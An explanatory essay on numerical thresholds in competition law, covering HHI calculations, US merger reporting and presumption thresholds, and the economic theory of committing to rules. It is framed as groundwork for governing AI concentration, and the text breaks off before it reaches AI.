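# Numerical Thresholds in Competition Law as Triggers Fixed in Advance, and Whether AI Concentration Could Be Governed the Same Way

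## Market concentration and the legal effect of crossing a number

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, governs agreements between rival companies, the conduct of dominant companies, and mergers that would leave customers with fewer sellers. Much of it rests on judgement. To decide whether a merger would harm competition, for example, a court or regulator weighs evidence about how customers, rivals and prices would probably respond. In a few places, however, lawmakers and agencies have set a number in advance and attached a consequence to crossing it. These thresholds differ in what they measure and in the consequences they trigger.

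A precommitted trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated legal consequence when it is met. Whether such triggers could govern frontier AI developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, depends partly on how they have worked in competition law. Some triggers in competition law use a measure of market concentration, the extent to which a few firms account for most of a market's sales.

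### Markets and shares

Before an authority can calculate a firm's market share, it has to define the relevant market, which is the set of products and places within which it will count firms' shares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a section of the merger guidelines that the department issues jointly with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes a common method called the hypothetical monopolist test. The analyst takes a candidate group of products and imagines that a single profit-maximising firm sells all of them, while the terms of everything outside the group stay the same. The analyst then asks whether that firm would impose a small but significant and lasting price increase, often five percent, on at least one of the products. The group can serve as a relevant market if the increase would be profitable, but it is too narrow if so many customers would switch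 to products outside the group that the increase would be unprofitable.

More than one group can pass. A narrow market can sit inside a broad one, and the Justice Department concedes that there can be "many places to draw that line". Companies have an interest in where that line is drawn. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, a teaching note (Snyder, 2024), gives the example of Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, who told Congress in 2020 that the company accounted for less than 1% of a $25 trillion global retail market. That figure is weak evidence of Amazon's position in a narrower market, such as online book sales in one country.

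The authority then has to choose what to count. Revenue is often the easiest, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration* also lists units sold, revenue from recently won customers, production capacity, and number of users where price plays little part. The choice can matter a good deal, because a cheap product that customers accept in place of an expensive one may have a small share of the market's revenue but a large share of its unit sales. The authority also has to decide which firms to count, since the guidelines include companies that have committed to entering the market soon and others that could enter quickly at little unrecoverable cost.

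### The arithmetic of concentration

The simplest measure of a market's concentration is the four-firm concentration ratio, the combined share of its four largest firms. In a market with six firms whose shares are 25, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 10 percent, the ratio is 25 + 20 + 20 + 15 = 80 percent.

The ratio ignores how the four firms divide their 80 percent. A textbook passage, uLearngo's *The Herfindahl-Hirshman Index*, illustrates this with two industries that also have a ratio of 80. In one, five firms hold 20 percent each. In the other, which is close to monopoly, one firm holds 77 percent and every rival holds 1 percent.

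The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) separates such cases. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in the market, and squaring gives large firms extra weight. For the six-firm market:

HHI = 25² + 20² + 20² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 625 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 1,850

The index is 2,000 for the first of the textbook's two industries and 5,952 for the second. It is 10,000 (100²) for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of very many tiny firms. ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024) notes that some economists write shares as fractions instead, which makes the maximum one. On that scale, the index for the six-firm market is 0.185.

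According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the measure rises both when a market has fewer firms and when their sizes grow more unequal. Of the 1,850 points, about 1,667 come from the number of firms, since six firms of equal size would score 10,000 ÷ 6. The other 183 come from the differences in size among the six.

Suppose now that the two smallest firms merge. Their two squares of 100 disappear and one square of 400 replaces them, so the index rises by 200 points to 2,050. The general rule takes one line of algebra. If the merging firms have shares *a* and *b*, the change in HHI is

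(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

which here is 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. No other firm's share enters the formula. The same two firms would add 200 points in a market with one giant rival or with eighty small ones, although the level of the index would be very different.

| Merger in the six-firm market | Four-firm ratio afterwards | Change in HHI | HHI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | – | 1,850 |
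| 10 and 10 | 85 | 200 | 2,050 |
| 15 and 10 | 90 | 300 | 2,150 |
| 25 and 20 | 90 | 1,000 | 2,850 |

The four-firm ratio misses the difference between the mergers in the last two rows. Both raise the ratio to 90, but one creates a firm with a quarter of the market and the other creates a firm with nearly half. The US Justice Department used the four-firm ratio in its first merger guidelines, in 1968, and replaced it with the HHI in 1982 (Nocke and Whinston, *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, 2022).

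Nocke and Whinston describe the usual calculation as naive because it adds together the merging firms' pre-merger market shares. If the merged firm raised its prices, it would lose some customers to rivals and end up with a smaller share than that sum. But a threshold that applies before a deal closes has to use data available by then, and an authority can observe the pre-merger shares.

The arithmetic is exact once the shares are known, but the shares depend on how the market is defined. Suppose customers of the two smallest firms see only one of the 20 percent firms as a real alternative, so an authority defines the market as those three firms. The shares become 50, 25 and 25, and the same merger adds 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 points. If the market is instead twice the original size, each small firm has 5 percent and the merger adds 50 points. The companies, their products and the deal are the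 same in all three calculations. Because the formula multiplies two shares, doubling the size of the market cuts the change in HHI to a quarter. A party that wants to change the result will therefore usually achieve more by disputing the market definition than by correcting sales figures.

### Three things a number can do

The least intrusive consequence is a duty to report. Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies that plan a merger above a set size must notify the Justice Department and the FTC, then wait before completing it so that the agencies have time to review it. Crossing this notification threshold implies nothing about whether the deal is lawful. PolicyRisk's *Merger Rules Updated* lists the thresholds, which are sums of money, and they depend mainly on the value of the deal. A company that buys its way into a market where it had no sales may therefore have to file even though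 the HHI does not change, while two small firms that together supply a whole town may be able to merge without filing.

Crossing a number can also change who must produce evidence. Under the US structural presumption, courts presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises concentration past a set level, unless the parties show otherwise. *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024), a US government submission to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out the sequence. The government first defines a market and shows that the merger would concentrate it unduly. The companies must then produce evidence that the market shares give a false picture of the merger's likely effect. If they do, the government must bring further evidence of harm. The government keeps the burden of persuasion throughout, so it loses if the court is undecided. The presumption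 spares the government from having to prove from scratch, in each case, that mergers of this sort tend to do damage.

The remaining consequence of crossing a threshold is a status that carries continuing duties. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), Regulation (EU) 2022/1925, imposes a list of duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, covering how they run "core platform services" such as search engines and app stores. Its thresholds are based on a company's turnover or market value and on its number of users. A merger is a single event that a court can allow or stop, whereas a gatekeeper remains under supervision. *The DMA in action*, an article on the Commission's early practice, describes how the Commission first designates a company and then polices its compliance.

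Of the three regimes, only the structural presumption measures concentration. The others measure size, which can change while concentration stays the same. If every firm in the six-firm market sold four times as much next year, each firm's turnover would quadruple but the HHI would still be 1,850. At a December 2024 roundtable, the OECD secretariat nonetheless cited the DMA as an example of a structural approach to competition policy, according to the OECD's *Summary of discussion of the Roundtable on the Use of Structural Presumptions* (2025). The label fits only loosely, because turnover and user numbers give some indication of a company's weight in the economy but do not take its rivals into account.

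A threshold can also benefit companies by creating a safe harbour, a range of values within which an authority says it is unlikely to object. The European Commission's *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024) describes market-share limits that create safe harbours for many agreements between companies, and others that qualify mergers for a simplified procedure. Firms can check these limits themselves before signing, which spares them and the Commission a full assessment of deals that seldom raise competition concerns.

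### Rebuttable presumptions and absolute rules

Salop (2017), in *An Enquiry Meet for the Case*, defines a presumption as an inference from one fact, A, to another, B. In a merger case, A is the concentration figure and B is the likely harm to competition. A presumption is rebuttable if the affected party may overturn it with evidence, and Salop distinguishes two ways to do this. The party can undermine the presumption by showing that A is false. The merging firms in the example might prove that the market is twice as wide and the change in HHI is 50 points. Alternatively, the party can accept A but offset the presumption with other evidence, perhaps that new competitors would enter as soon as prices rose. An undermined presumption drops out of the case, while an offset one usually keeps some weight.

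An absolute rule does not allow the second kind of answer. The standard example is price fixing among competitors, which US courts condemn without hearing evidence that the agreed prices were reasonable. The companies can deny that they made an agreement, but they cannot argue that it did no harm. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Presume at Your Peril* (2025) traces presumptions mainly to accumulated experience with a type of conduct, and secondarily to the wish to save enforcement resources. It adds that saving resources rarely supports an irrebuttable presumption.

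The three regimes fall at different points on this range. A duty to report is close to absolute, since companies cannot avoid filing by showing that their deal is harmless. Companies can rebut the structural presumption. The DMA combines numbers with judgement. Article 3, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 3 Designation of gatekeepers*, requires a company to have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, provide an important gateway between businesses and end users, and hold an entrenched and durable position. It presumes that a company meets each requirement if it reaches certain figures.

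### Two ways to be wrong

Any trigger will sometimes produce a false positive, by firing on a harmless case, or a false negative, by missing a harmful one. Concentration measures can produce both. In a market that newcomers can enter cheaply, two firms with large shares may have no power to raise prices, because higher prices would attract competitors. Where products differ a great deal, a firm with a small share may have considerable power over the customers who want its version, and its merger with the maker of the closest substitute can hurt them without raising the concentration index much.

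Lowering the threshold catches more harmful mergers but also more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. At the roundtable, the OECD's secretariat likewise described structural presumptions as reducing false negatives while increasing the risk of false positives. Allowing rebuttal lets companies contest false positives case by case, but it makes proceedings longer and more expensive. It doesn't help with false negatives, which an authority can catch only if it remains free to act below the threshold.

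The two errors may differ in cost. Salop supposes conduct that would gain consumers $10 million if beneficial and cost them $20 million if harmful. If the probability of harm is 40 percent, permitting the conduct costs consumers $2 million on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2). The break-even probability here is one third, so a rule that prohibited conduct only when harm was more likely than not would permit some conduct that costs consumers money on average.

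The same reasoning indicates how much evidence should overturn a presumption. In another of Salop's examples, a type of conduct is twice as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and the two errors cost the same. The company's evidence should then prevail only if it is more than twice as likely to appear when the conduct is beneficial as when it is harmful. In symbols, where *E* is the evidence and *R* is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive, rebuttal should succeed when

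P(*E* | beneficial) ÷ P(*E* | harmful) > *R* × P(harmful) ÷ P(beneficial)

If the two errors are equally costly, *R* is 1 and the right-hand side is 2. With the $20 million and $10 million stakes, *R* is 2, and the evidence has to be more than four times as likely under the benign explanation. Salop does not expect judges to do this calculation, and nobody has reliable values for the formula in a typical merger. The formula is useful because it shows that the strength of a presumption should depend on two separate things, how often harm occurs and the relative cost of the errors.

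Some of the errors never reach a court. Companies read the rule before they act, so a strict threshold may deter them from proposing beneficial mergers, and a lax one may invite harmful deals. Salop counts both as errors of the rule, even if judges apply it perfectly, and admits that their size is hard to gauge. The harm from a false positive also depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. A duty to report brings a filing fee, legal bills and some delay. A mistaken presumption can end a worthwhile merger, and a mistaken designation imposes duties on a company year after year.

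## The US thresholds for reporting mergers and presuming them unlawful

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust statute of 1914, prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The duty to report large deals and the structural presumption are numerical rules that help the government enforce it. Congress set the numbers for reporting, while the agencies chose those for the presumption and have changed them twice since adopting the HHI in 1982.

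### Which deals the parties must report

Congress added the reporting duty to the Clayton Act through the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, whether the duty applies depends first on the deal's value (the size-of-transaction test). This value includes all the voting shares and assets of the target that the buyer would hold after the deal, so a buyer cannot avoid the duty by splitting up its purchases. For example, a company that already owns $100 million of a rival's shares would cross the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million by buying another $40 million.

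The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) lists the figures in force since February 17, 2026. Together with the statute, they produce three bands:

| Value of the buyer's holding after the deal | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|
| Up to $133.9 million | No |
| Above $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million | Yes, if one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million |
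| Above $535.5 million | Yes, whatever the size of the parties |

The condition in the middle row is the size-of-person test. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that it applies to each side's ultimate parent, so a small subsidiary of a large group counts as large. Under the statute, a small manufacturer being acquired can meet the $26.8 million threshold with either sales or assets, but for other small targets only assets count. A buyer with $1 billion in assets could therefore pay $400 million for an online service with $60 million in sales and $20 million in assets without reporting the purchase, but would have to report buying a toy manufacturer with the same sales and assets at the same price.

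Congress exempted some deals from reporting whatever their value, including purchases of goods or real estate in the ordinary course of business, purchases of bonds and other debt without voting rights, and share purchases that leave the buyer with no more than 10 percent of a company's voting shares, if the buyer wants them solely as an investment. The FTC, with the Justice Department's agreement, can make rules exempting other classes of deal that are unlikely to break the antitrust laws.

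The Act itself sets lower figures of $50 million and $200 million for the transaction, and $10 million and $100 million for the parties. The two transaction figures come from an amendment passed in 2000, which raised the reporting threshold starting in 2001. Every year the FTC scales up all four figures by the growth in gross national product, the total income of the country's residents, since the fiscal year that ended in September 2003. By 2026 the multiplier had reached about 2.678, which brought the $50 million threshold to $133.9 million. That was about 6 percent above the 2025 threshold of $126.4 million, which is listed in the table in Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026).

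This yearly revision follows gross national product, which grows when prices rise and also when the country produces more. Squire Patton Boggs (2026), another law firm, is therefore not quite right to describe the revision as an adjustment for inflation. In a growing economy the threshold rises faster than prices, so a deal whose real value never changes can drop below it after some years. The smallest reportable deal stays roughly the same size relative to the whole economy.

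### One deal through the process

Suppose the two smallest firms in the six-firm market want to merge. Each has 10 percent of the market's $2 billion in annual sales, or $200 million, and sells nothing elsewhere. One offers $400 million for all the shares of the other. The buyer has $300 million in total assets and the target has $150 million.

The price puts the deal in the middle band, so whether it must be reported depends on the size of the parties. The buyer's sales are too low to meet the $267.8 million test, but its assets are high enough, and the target meets the $26.8 million test. Both companies must therefore file, and the fee for a deal of this value is $110,000. Fees run from $35,000 for the smallest reportable deals to $2.46 million for those of $5.869 billion or more.

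The standard waiting period is 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is making a cash tender offer, meaning an offer to buy shares for cash directly from the target's shareholders. Under the standard period, if the agencies receive both filings on June 1, 2026, the companies must wait until July 1. The agencies may end the wait early. If they let it run out, the companies may merge, but the agencies have not approved the merger, and under the Act the government can still challenge it later.

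The agency reviewing the deal may instead issue a second request, a demand for detailed information and documents, before the first period expires. The companies then cannot close until they have answered and a further period has passed, usually 30 days (10 for a cash tender offer). Much of the delay therefore depends on how quickly they can assemble the material. They may appeal to a senior official outside the investigation if they think the request is unduly burdensome.

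After October 15, only a federal court can extend the wait. An agency that wants to stop the merger has to sue, and will normally ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that prevents the companies from closing while the case continues. In practice, the statutory periods are a minimum. The FTC filed suit against Cintas's $5.5 billion purchase of UniFirst on December 2, 2026, two months after both companies had certified that they had substantially complied with their second requests (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*).

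Few deals reach that stage. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal 2025 and a preliminary 2,555 in fiscal 2026. The 2026 figure may be revised down, as the 2025 figure was from a preliminary 2,101. In 2026 the Justice Department introduced a narrower "targeted" second request. Attorneys at the firm Paul Weiss interpret it as friendly to business in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*.

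A company that closes a reportable merger without filing, or before the waiting period ends, is liable for a civil penalty. The government does not have to show that the merger harmed anyone. The statute sets the penalty at up to $10,000 for each day of violation, an amount the government now adjusts upwards for inflation. A settlement awaiting court approval in December 2026 would require the investment firm KKR to pay $250 million over alleged filing violations.

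A different price or smaller buyer could have changed whether the two firms had to file. At a price of $120 million, they would not have had to. At $400 million, they would also have been exempt if the buyer's assets had been $250 million. At $600 million, they would have had to file however small they were. The merger raises the HHI by 200 points in all of these cases.

### The expanded form of 2025

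The Act lets the FTC decide what a filing must contain, as long as the information is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal would be unlawful. The FTC used that power to write a much longer form, which took effect in February 2025. A federal judge in Texas struck down the form on February 12, 2026, and on March 19 an appeals court refused to keep it in force while the FTC appealed (Greenfield, Lange and colleagues, *What's Old Is New Again*, 2026).

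The judge focused on the new form's cost and the FTC's justification for it. By the FTC's own estimate, the form more than tripled the time and expense of filing. The court found that the commission had not substantiated its claim that the extra material was necessary and appropriate, according to the National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026). Companies went back to the old form, although the FTC said it would still accept the new one. The appeal was still pending on March 20, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2026). *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking* (Koenig, 2026) reported that within a week the two agencies were asking for public comments on a possible replacement, because they consider the old form "insufficient". The litigation did not affect the thresholds, which are in the statute.

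### The 1963 judgment behind the presumption

The structural presumption comes from *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), in which the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a merger between Philadelphia National Bank and Girard, the second and third largest banks in the Philadelphia area. The Court defined the relevant market as commercial banking in four counties. It conceded that larger borrowers could seek banks farther away and that very small ones could not, and called its choice of area a workable compromise.

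Section 7 requires a prediction about competition, and the Court considered the economic data for such predictions "both complex and elusive". It worried that businesses could not plan if they could not assess a merger's legal consequences. It also noted that Congress had strengthened section 7 in 1950 out of fear of rising concentration. It therefore held that in certain cases the government did not need elaborate proof of how a market worked. A court must block a merger that would produce a firm with an "undue percentage share" of the market and significantly increase concentration, unless evidence clearly shows that the merger is unlikely to harm competition.

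The merged bank would have had at least 30 percent of the market, a figure the Court reached by lowering the raw percentages to allow for gaps in the data. The Court declined to name the smallest share that would be too large, but said that 30 percent clearly was. It also noted that the merger would have raised the combined share of the two largest banks from 44 to 59 percent.

Economists and lawyers had already proposed stricter thresholds. The Court cited suggestions of 20 and 25 percent for the merged firm's share, and one test based on a rise in concentration of 7 or 8 percent, but saw no need to choose among them. It added that a share below 30 percent would not imply that a merger was lawful. The judgment therefore created a presumption without setting a precise threshold for triggering it.

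The Court rejected the banks' attempts at rebuttal. Bank officers testified that competition was vigorous and would remain so, but the Court gave this little weight because they offered no concrete reasons. The banks said dissatisfied customers could turn to about 40 other banks in the area. The Court replied that customers have alternatives in every market short of monopoly. It also refused to let the merged bank's ability to compete with New York banks for very large loans offset harm in Philadelphia, because the same reasoning would allow all the city's banks to merge into one, as it would still be smaller than the largest bank in New York.

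### The numbers from 1968 to 2023

Five years after the judgment, the Justice Department published its first merger guidelines, which replaced the Court's general language with a schedule of market shares. Where the four largest firms held about 75 percent of the market or more, the department would ordinarily challenge a merger between two firms with 4 percent each, a firm with 10 percent buying one with 2 percent, or a firm with 15 percent buying one with 1 percent. Those mergers would raise the HHI by 32, 40 and 30 points. The department argued that it focused on market structure because structure tends to control how firms behave, and that firms are less likely to compete hard on price when a few of them account for most sales.

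Under its 1968 policy, the Justice Department disfavored mergers between firms with market shares as low as 5 percent each, even in unconcentrated markets, according to Business Law Today's *Progression and Retrogression in Antitrust Scrutiny under the Merger Guidelines*.

The 1982 revision introduced the HHI and was more permissive toward mergers. It classed a market as "highly concentrated" above 1,800 points and treated an increase of 100 points as significant, about three times the increases in the 1968 schedule. The Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines* (1982) justified this on the grounds that most mergers are beneficial or neutral, and that the department wanted to avoid interfering with them unnecessarily while still stopping harmful ones early.

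William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, kept strictly to the new numbers. According to a column published by PYMNTS (2023), the 1982 guidelines made merger law more predictable than any others before or since. The 1984 revision kept the numbers but made them less decisive. It added that concentration figures were only a starting point, and the department announced that it would apply its standards flexibly. A company could still calculate its HHI but was less able to predict from it what the department would do.

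In 1992 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines together for the first time, and again left the thresholds unchanged. The Department of Justice (1992) said the guidelines would set out the analysis behind enforcement and help businesses avoid antitrust problems when planning mergers. The agencies would consider concentration first and then the other features of the market. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (1997) kept both this order and the thresholds.

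The agencies raised the thresholds in 2010. They would now presume that a merger was likely to enhance market power, the ability to charge more than competition would allow, only if it left the HHI above 2,500 and increased it by more than 200. In a press release reproduced in the course materials *Predicting Merger Antitrust Outcomes* (2022), they said the new guidelines would represent their review process more accurately, and they denied any change in the direction of policy. If so, the 1982 thresholds had stopped describing how officials decided cases some time before 2010, and the agencies changed the published numbers to match their practice.

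In 2023 the agencies restored the original HHI thresholds. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, they presume harm if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. They explain in an endnote that experience and evidence since 2010 had persuaded them that the original thresholds better reflected the law and the risks to competition, but the endnote does not identify that evidence.

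| Guidelines | Concentration after the merger | Increase caused by the merger |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Four largest firms already hold about 75% or more | For example, a 10% firm buys one with 2% or more |
| 1982, 1984, 1992, 1997 | HHI above 1,800 | More than 100 |
| 2010 | HHI above 2,500 | More than 200 |
| 2023 | HHI above 1,800, or merged firm above 30% | More than 100 |

The 2023 share test was not in the 2010 guidelines. The law firm Paul Weiss traces the test's 30 percent threshold to the Philadelphia judgment. The 100-point increase that the test also requires has a weaker link to that case. The Court's figures imply that Girard had about 15 percent of the market, the difference between 44 and 59 percent, and Philadelphia National Bank was larger. The merger would therefore have added at least 2 × 15 × 15 = 450 points. The Court did not consider whether a much smaller increase should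 have the same effect.

### The six-firm market under the 2010 and 2023 tests

Merging the two 10 percent firms would raise the HHI by 200, to 2,050. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies would not have presumed harm, because the HHI would be below 2,500 and the increase would not exceed 200. Under the 2023 guidelines, they would presume harm, because 2,050 is above 1,800 and 200 is above 100. The merged firm's 20 percent share is too low for the alternative test, but meeting the HHI test is enough.

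| Merger | Merged firm's share | HHI afterwards | Change | Presumption in 2010 | Presumption in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20% | 2,050 | 200 | No | Yes |
| 15 and 10 | 25% | 2,150 | 300 | No | Yes |
| 25 and 20 | 45% | 2,850 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

The 1968 policy would have caught all three, since the four largest firms in this market hold 80 percent before any merger.

Four firms of equal size give an HHI of exactly 2,500, so the 2010 presumption could not apply to a merger that left four equal competitors. The 2023 threshold falls between the HHI for five equal firms, 2,000, and the HHI for six, 1,667. Two merging firms of equal size would each need more than 10 percent of the market to raise the HHI by over 200 points, as the 2010 presumption required, but only a little over 7 percent to raise it by over 100, as the 2023 presumption requires.

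The 30 percent test matters only where the HHI stays at 1,800 or below. Suppose one firm has 30 percent of a market, another has 2 percent, and 68 more have 1 percent each. If the largest firm buys the one with 2 percent, the HHI rises by 120 points to 1,092. That is far below 1,800, but the merged firm has 32 percent of the market, so the agencies would presume harm.

The agencies expect stronger rebuttal evidence the further a merger exceeds the thresholds. The companies with 10 percent each would therefore find the presumption easier to rebut than the two largest firms would, although the same presumption applies to both mergers. The agencies may also count significant competitors instead of using the HHI. They consider this most useful when shares are hard to measure or when there is a clear gap between the main firms and the rest.

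### Who can change the numbers

The FTC has little say over the reporting thresholds. It must update them each year by a formula that Congress wrote, and it cannot raise them to relieve overworked staff or lower them to be notified of more deals. A larger change requires new legislation. Unless an exemption applies, an agency also cannot waive the filing for a merger it considers harmless.

The presumption comes from a 1963 Supreme Court judgment, which courts must follow unless the Court itself modifies it, but the HHI thresholds are the agencies' own reading of what counts as undue concentration. The Department of Justice's *Overview* of the 2023 guidelines states that the guidelines create no rights or obligations and do not limit the agencies' discretion. The agencies may therefore still sue over a merger that stays below 1,800 points on other grounds, for example because the two firms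 are particularly close competitors. A customer who fears higher prices also cannot force them to sue over a merger that exceeds that threshold.

Judges are also free to use other numbers. They often cited the HHI thresholds between 1982 and 2010, but only as persuasive guidance. Soon after the 2023 revision, the Congressional Research Service (2024) wrote that it was uncertain whether judges would give market structure as much independent weight as the agencies did.

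The agencies have therefore been able to change a merger's status without a change in the statute. A deal like that between the two 10 percent firms exceeded the published thresholds in 2009, fell below them in 2011 and exceeded them again in 2024, although Congress had not altered section 7's test of harm to competition in that time. Andrew Ferguson, as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, kept the 2023 guidelines in effect and argued that agencies should rewrite such documents sparingly, because constant turnover costs money and damages their credibility. No law prevents a later chairman from taking a different view. The guidelines still shaped the agencies' reviews in 2026, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

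Even the statutory thresholds commit the government to very little. They require companies to file and wait, but the agencies decide whether to issue a second request and whether to sue.

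## The theory of binding an authority to a number

An authority that is free to depart from its published number can adapt when the facts of a case surprise it. But economists have found several situations in which this freedom leaves the authority worse off, even though it could always choose to follow the number. This usually happens because companies act on their guess of what the authority will do.

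### Commitment in bargaining and in policy

A negotiator can sometimes gain by giving up options. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, so he would not believe a threat to refuse anything above $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

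The bet works only if the seller can see it and nobody can cancel it. Schelling points out that the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The two could also reach a stalemate if the seller has bound himself in the same way to accept no less than $19,000.

Legislation can bind a negotiator as the bet does. Schelling describes US officials negotiating with other governments under a law that Congress will not meet in time to change. The other governments have little reason to press for concessions that those officials have no power to make. In merger control, companies similarly have more reason to press an agency for a favourable settlement if it is free to grant one, though Schelling does not draw this parallel.

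In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that commitment can help even an authority that wants only what is best for the public and understands the economy well. They give the example of a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. If people build there anyway, the government's best response is to put up dams and levees, because the houses are already at risk. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. If the government could bind itself never to protect the plain, people wouldn't build there and it would avoid that expense.

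The general argument needs only two periods. Let *S* be social welfare, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies in the two periods, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ the public's decisions. The public's first decision depends partly on the policy it expects later. The best plan therefore chooses π₂ so that

∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂π₂) + (∂*X*₁/∂π₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0

where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the functions that relate the public's decisions to policy. The last term is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision, such as the effect of expected levees on building. An official who chooses π₂ in the second period cannot change *x*₁ any more and leaves that term out. The official's choice will match the best plan only if the term happens to be zero.

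Kydland and Prescott stress that this official takes full account of the future in each decision. The problem is that nothing makes later officials consider how people's expectations of them shaped earlier decisions. In their main application, officials who repeatedly try to reduce unemployment with unexpected inflation end up with high inflation that everyone expects and unemployment no lower than under stable prices. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

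Merger control follows the same order of events. Companies decide which deals to sign by predicting how the authority will respond, and the authority responds after they have decided.

### Who pays to give the law its content

Fixing a number in advance can also save money. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes laws by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a court or agency gives a standard much of its content afterwards, by applying it to what someone did. Section 7's ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition is a standard, while the duty to report a deal above $133.9 million, if the parties are large enough, is a rule.

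Rules usually cost more to create than standards, because someone has to work out in advance where the line should go. Standards cost more to use, because companies pay advisers to predict how a court would decide, and then the court has to work out the answer itself. The authority pays to draft a rule only once, so the rule's advantage grows with the number of cases. Suppose a rule costs 500 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 100 to write and 3 per case to apply. Their total costs are equal at 200 cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. US companies report more than 2,000 deals a year, but a single industry with five firms might see one merger in a decade.

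Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is set from how complex the law is. A rule can be elaborate, like the Justice Department's 1968 schedule of market shares, and a standard can depend on one simple question. The complaint that a numerical threshold is crude is therefore partly about its simplicity. Lawmakers could write a more detailed rule that caught fewer harmless cases, but it would take more work to draft and apply.

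Companies are also more likely to comply with a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. An HHI threshold is more expensive to check than a threshold based on a deal's value, because companies must first predict which market definition a court would accept. Disputes over that definition use up some of the money the threshold was meant to save.

### When firms know more than the agency

Firms often argue that a merger will cut costs, and they usually know more about those savings than the authority does. Besanko and Spulber (1993), in *Contested Mergers and Equilibrium Antitrust Policy*, studied an authority that cannot observe the savings but knows that firms consider them when deciding whether to propose a merger. They found that the authority can raise welfare by committing to a tougher standard than the one that would seem best in each individual case, because the commitment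 changes which mergers firms propose.

To illustrate, suppose 100 pairs of firms could merge. Fifty of the mergers would produce large savings and benefit society by 10 each, while the other 50 would produce small savings and harm society by 6 each. The firms can tell which kind a merger is, but the authority cannot. A merger would raise the firms' profits by 12 if the savings are large and by 4 if they are small. Preparing and defending a proposal costs 3.

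The authority does best to approve any merger once it is proposed, because the average merger is worth (10 − 6) ÷ 2 = 2. Firms therefore propose all 100. Society gains 500 − 300 = 200 from the mergers but spends 300 on the proposals, for a net loss of 100.

Now suppose the authority commits to a tougher standard under which 30 percent of proposals fail, whatever their savings. Firms with small savings can expect 0.7 × 4 − 3 = −0.2, so they make no proposals. Firms with large savings can still expect 0.7 × 12 − 3 = 5.4. They make 50 proposals, of which 35 succeed, and society gains 350 minus 150 in proposal costs, or 200.

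The authority then has a reason to break its word. Every proposal it now receives would benefit society, so it would like to approve all 50. If firms expected that, those with small savings would start proposing mergers again, just as people build on a flood plain when they expect levees.

One way around this problem is to give the decision to an agency with a stricter goal than society's. Pittman (2007), in *Consumer Surplus as the Appropriate Standard for Antitrust Enforcement*, cites several papers on agencies that consider only consumers' benefit. Such an agency may produce higher total welfare, including profits, than one that aims at total welfare. Firms that know they must satisfy the stricter agency may look for deals that achieve the savings with less damage to competition. Schelling had described a similar use of agents, in which a motorist's insurance company can threaten to go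 to court more credibly than the motorist can because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

### When firms choose which merger to propose

Nocke and Whinston (2013), in *Merger Policy with Merger Choice*, consider a firm that can choose one of several rivals to merge with. All firms sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to produce. Each possible merger would change the merged firm's unit cost by a random amount. The authority wants to maximise the expected gain to consumers and announces in advance which mergers it will approve. It can examine everything about the proposed merger but learns nothing about the alternatives. The firms propose whichever acceptable merger adds most to their joint profit.

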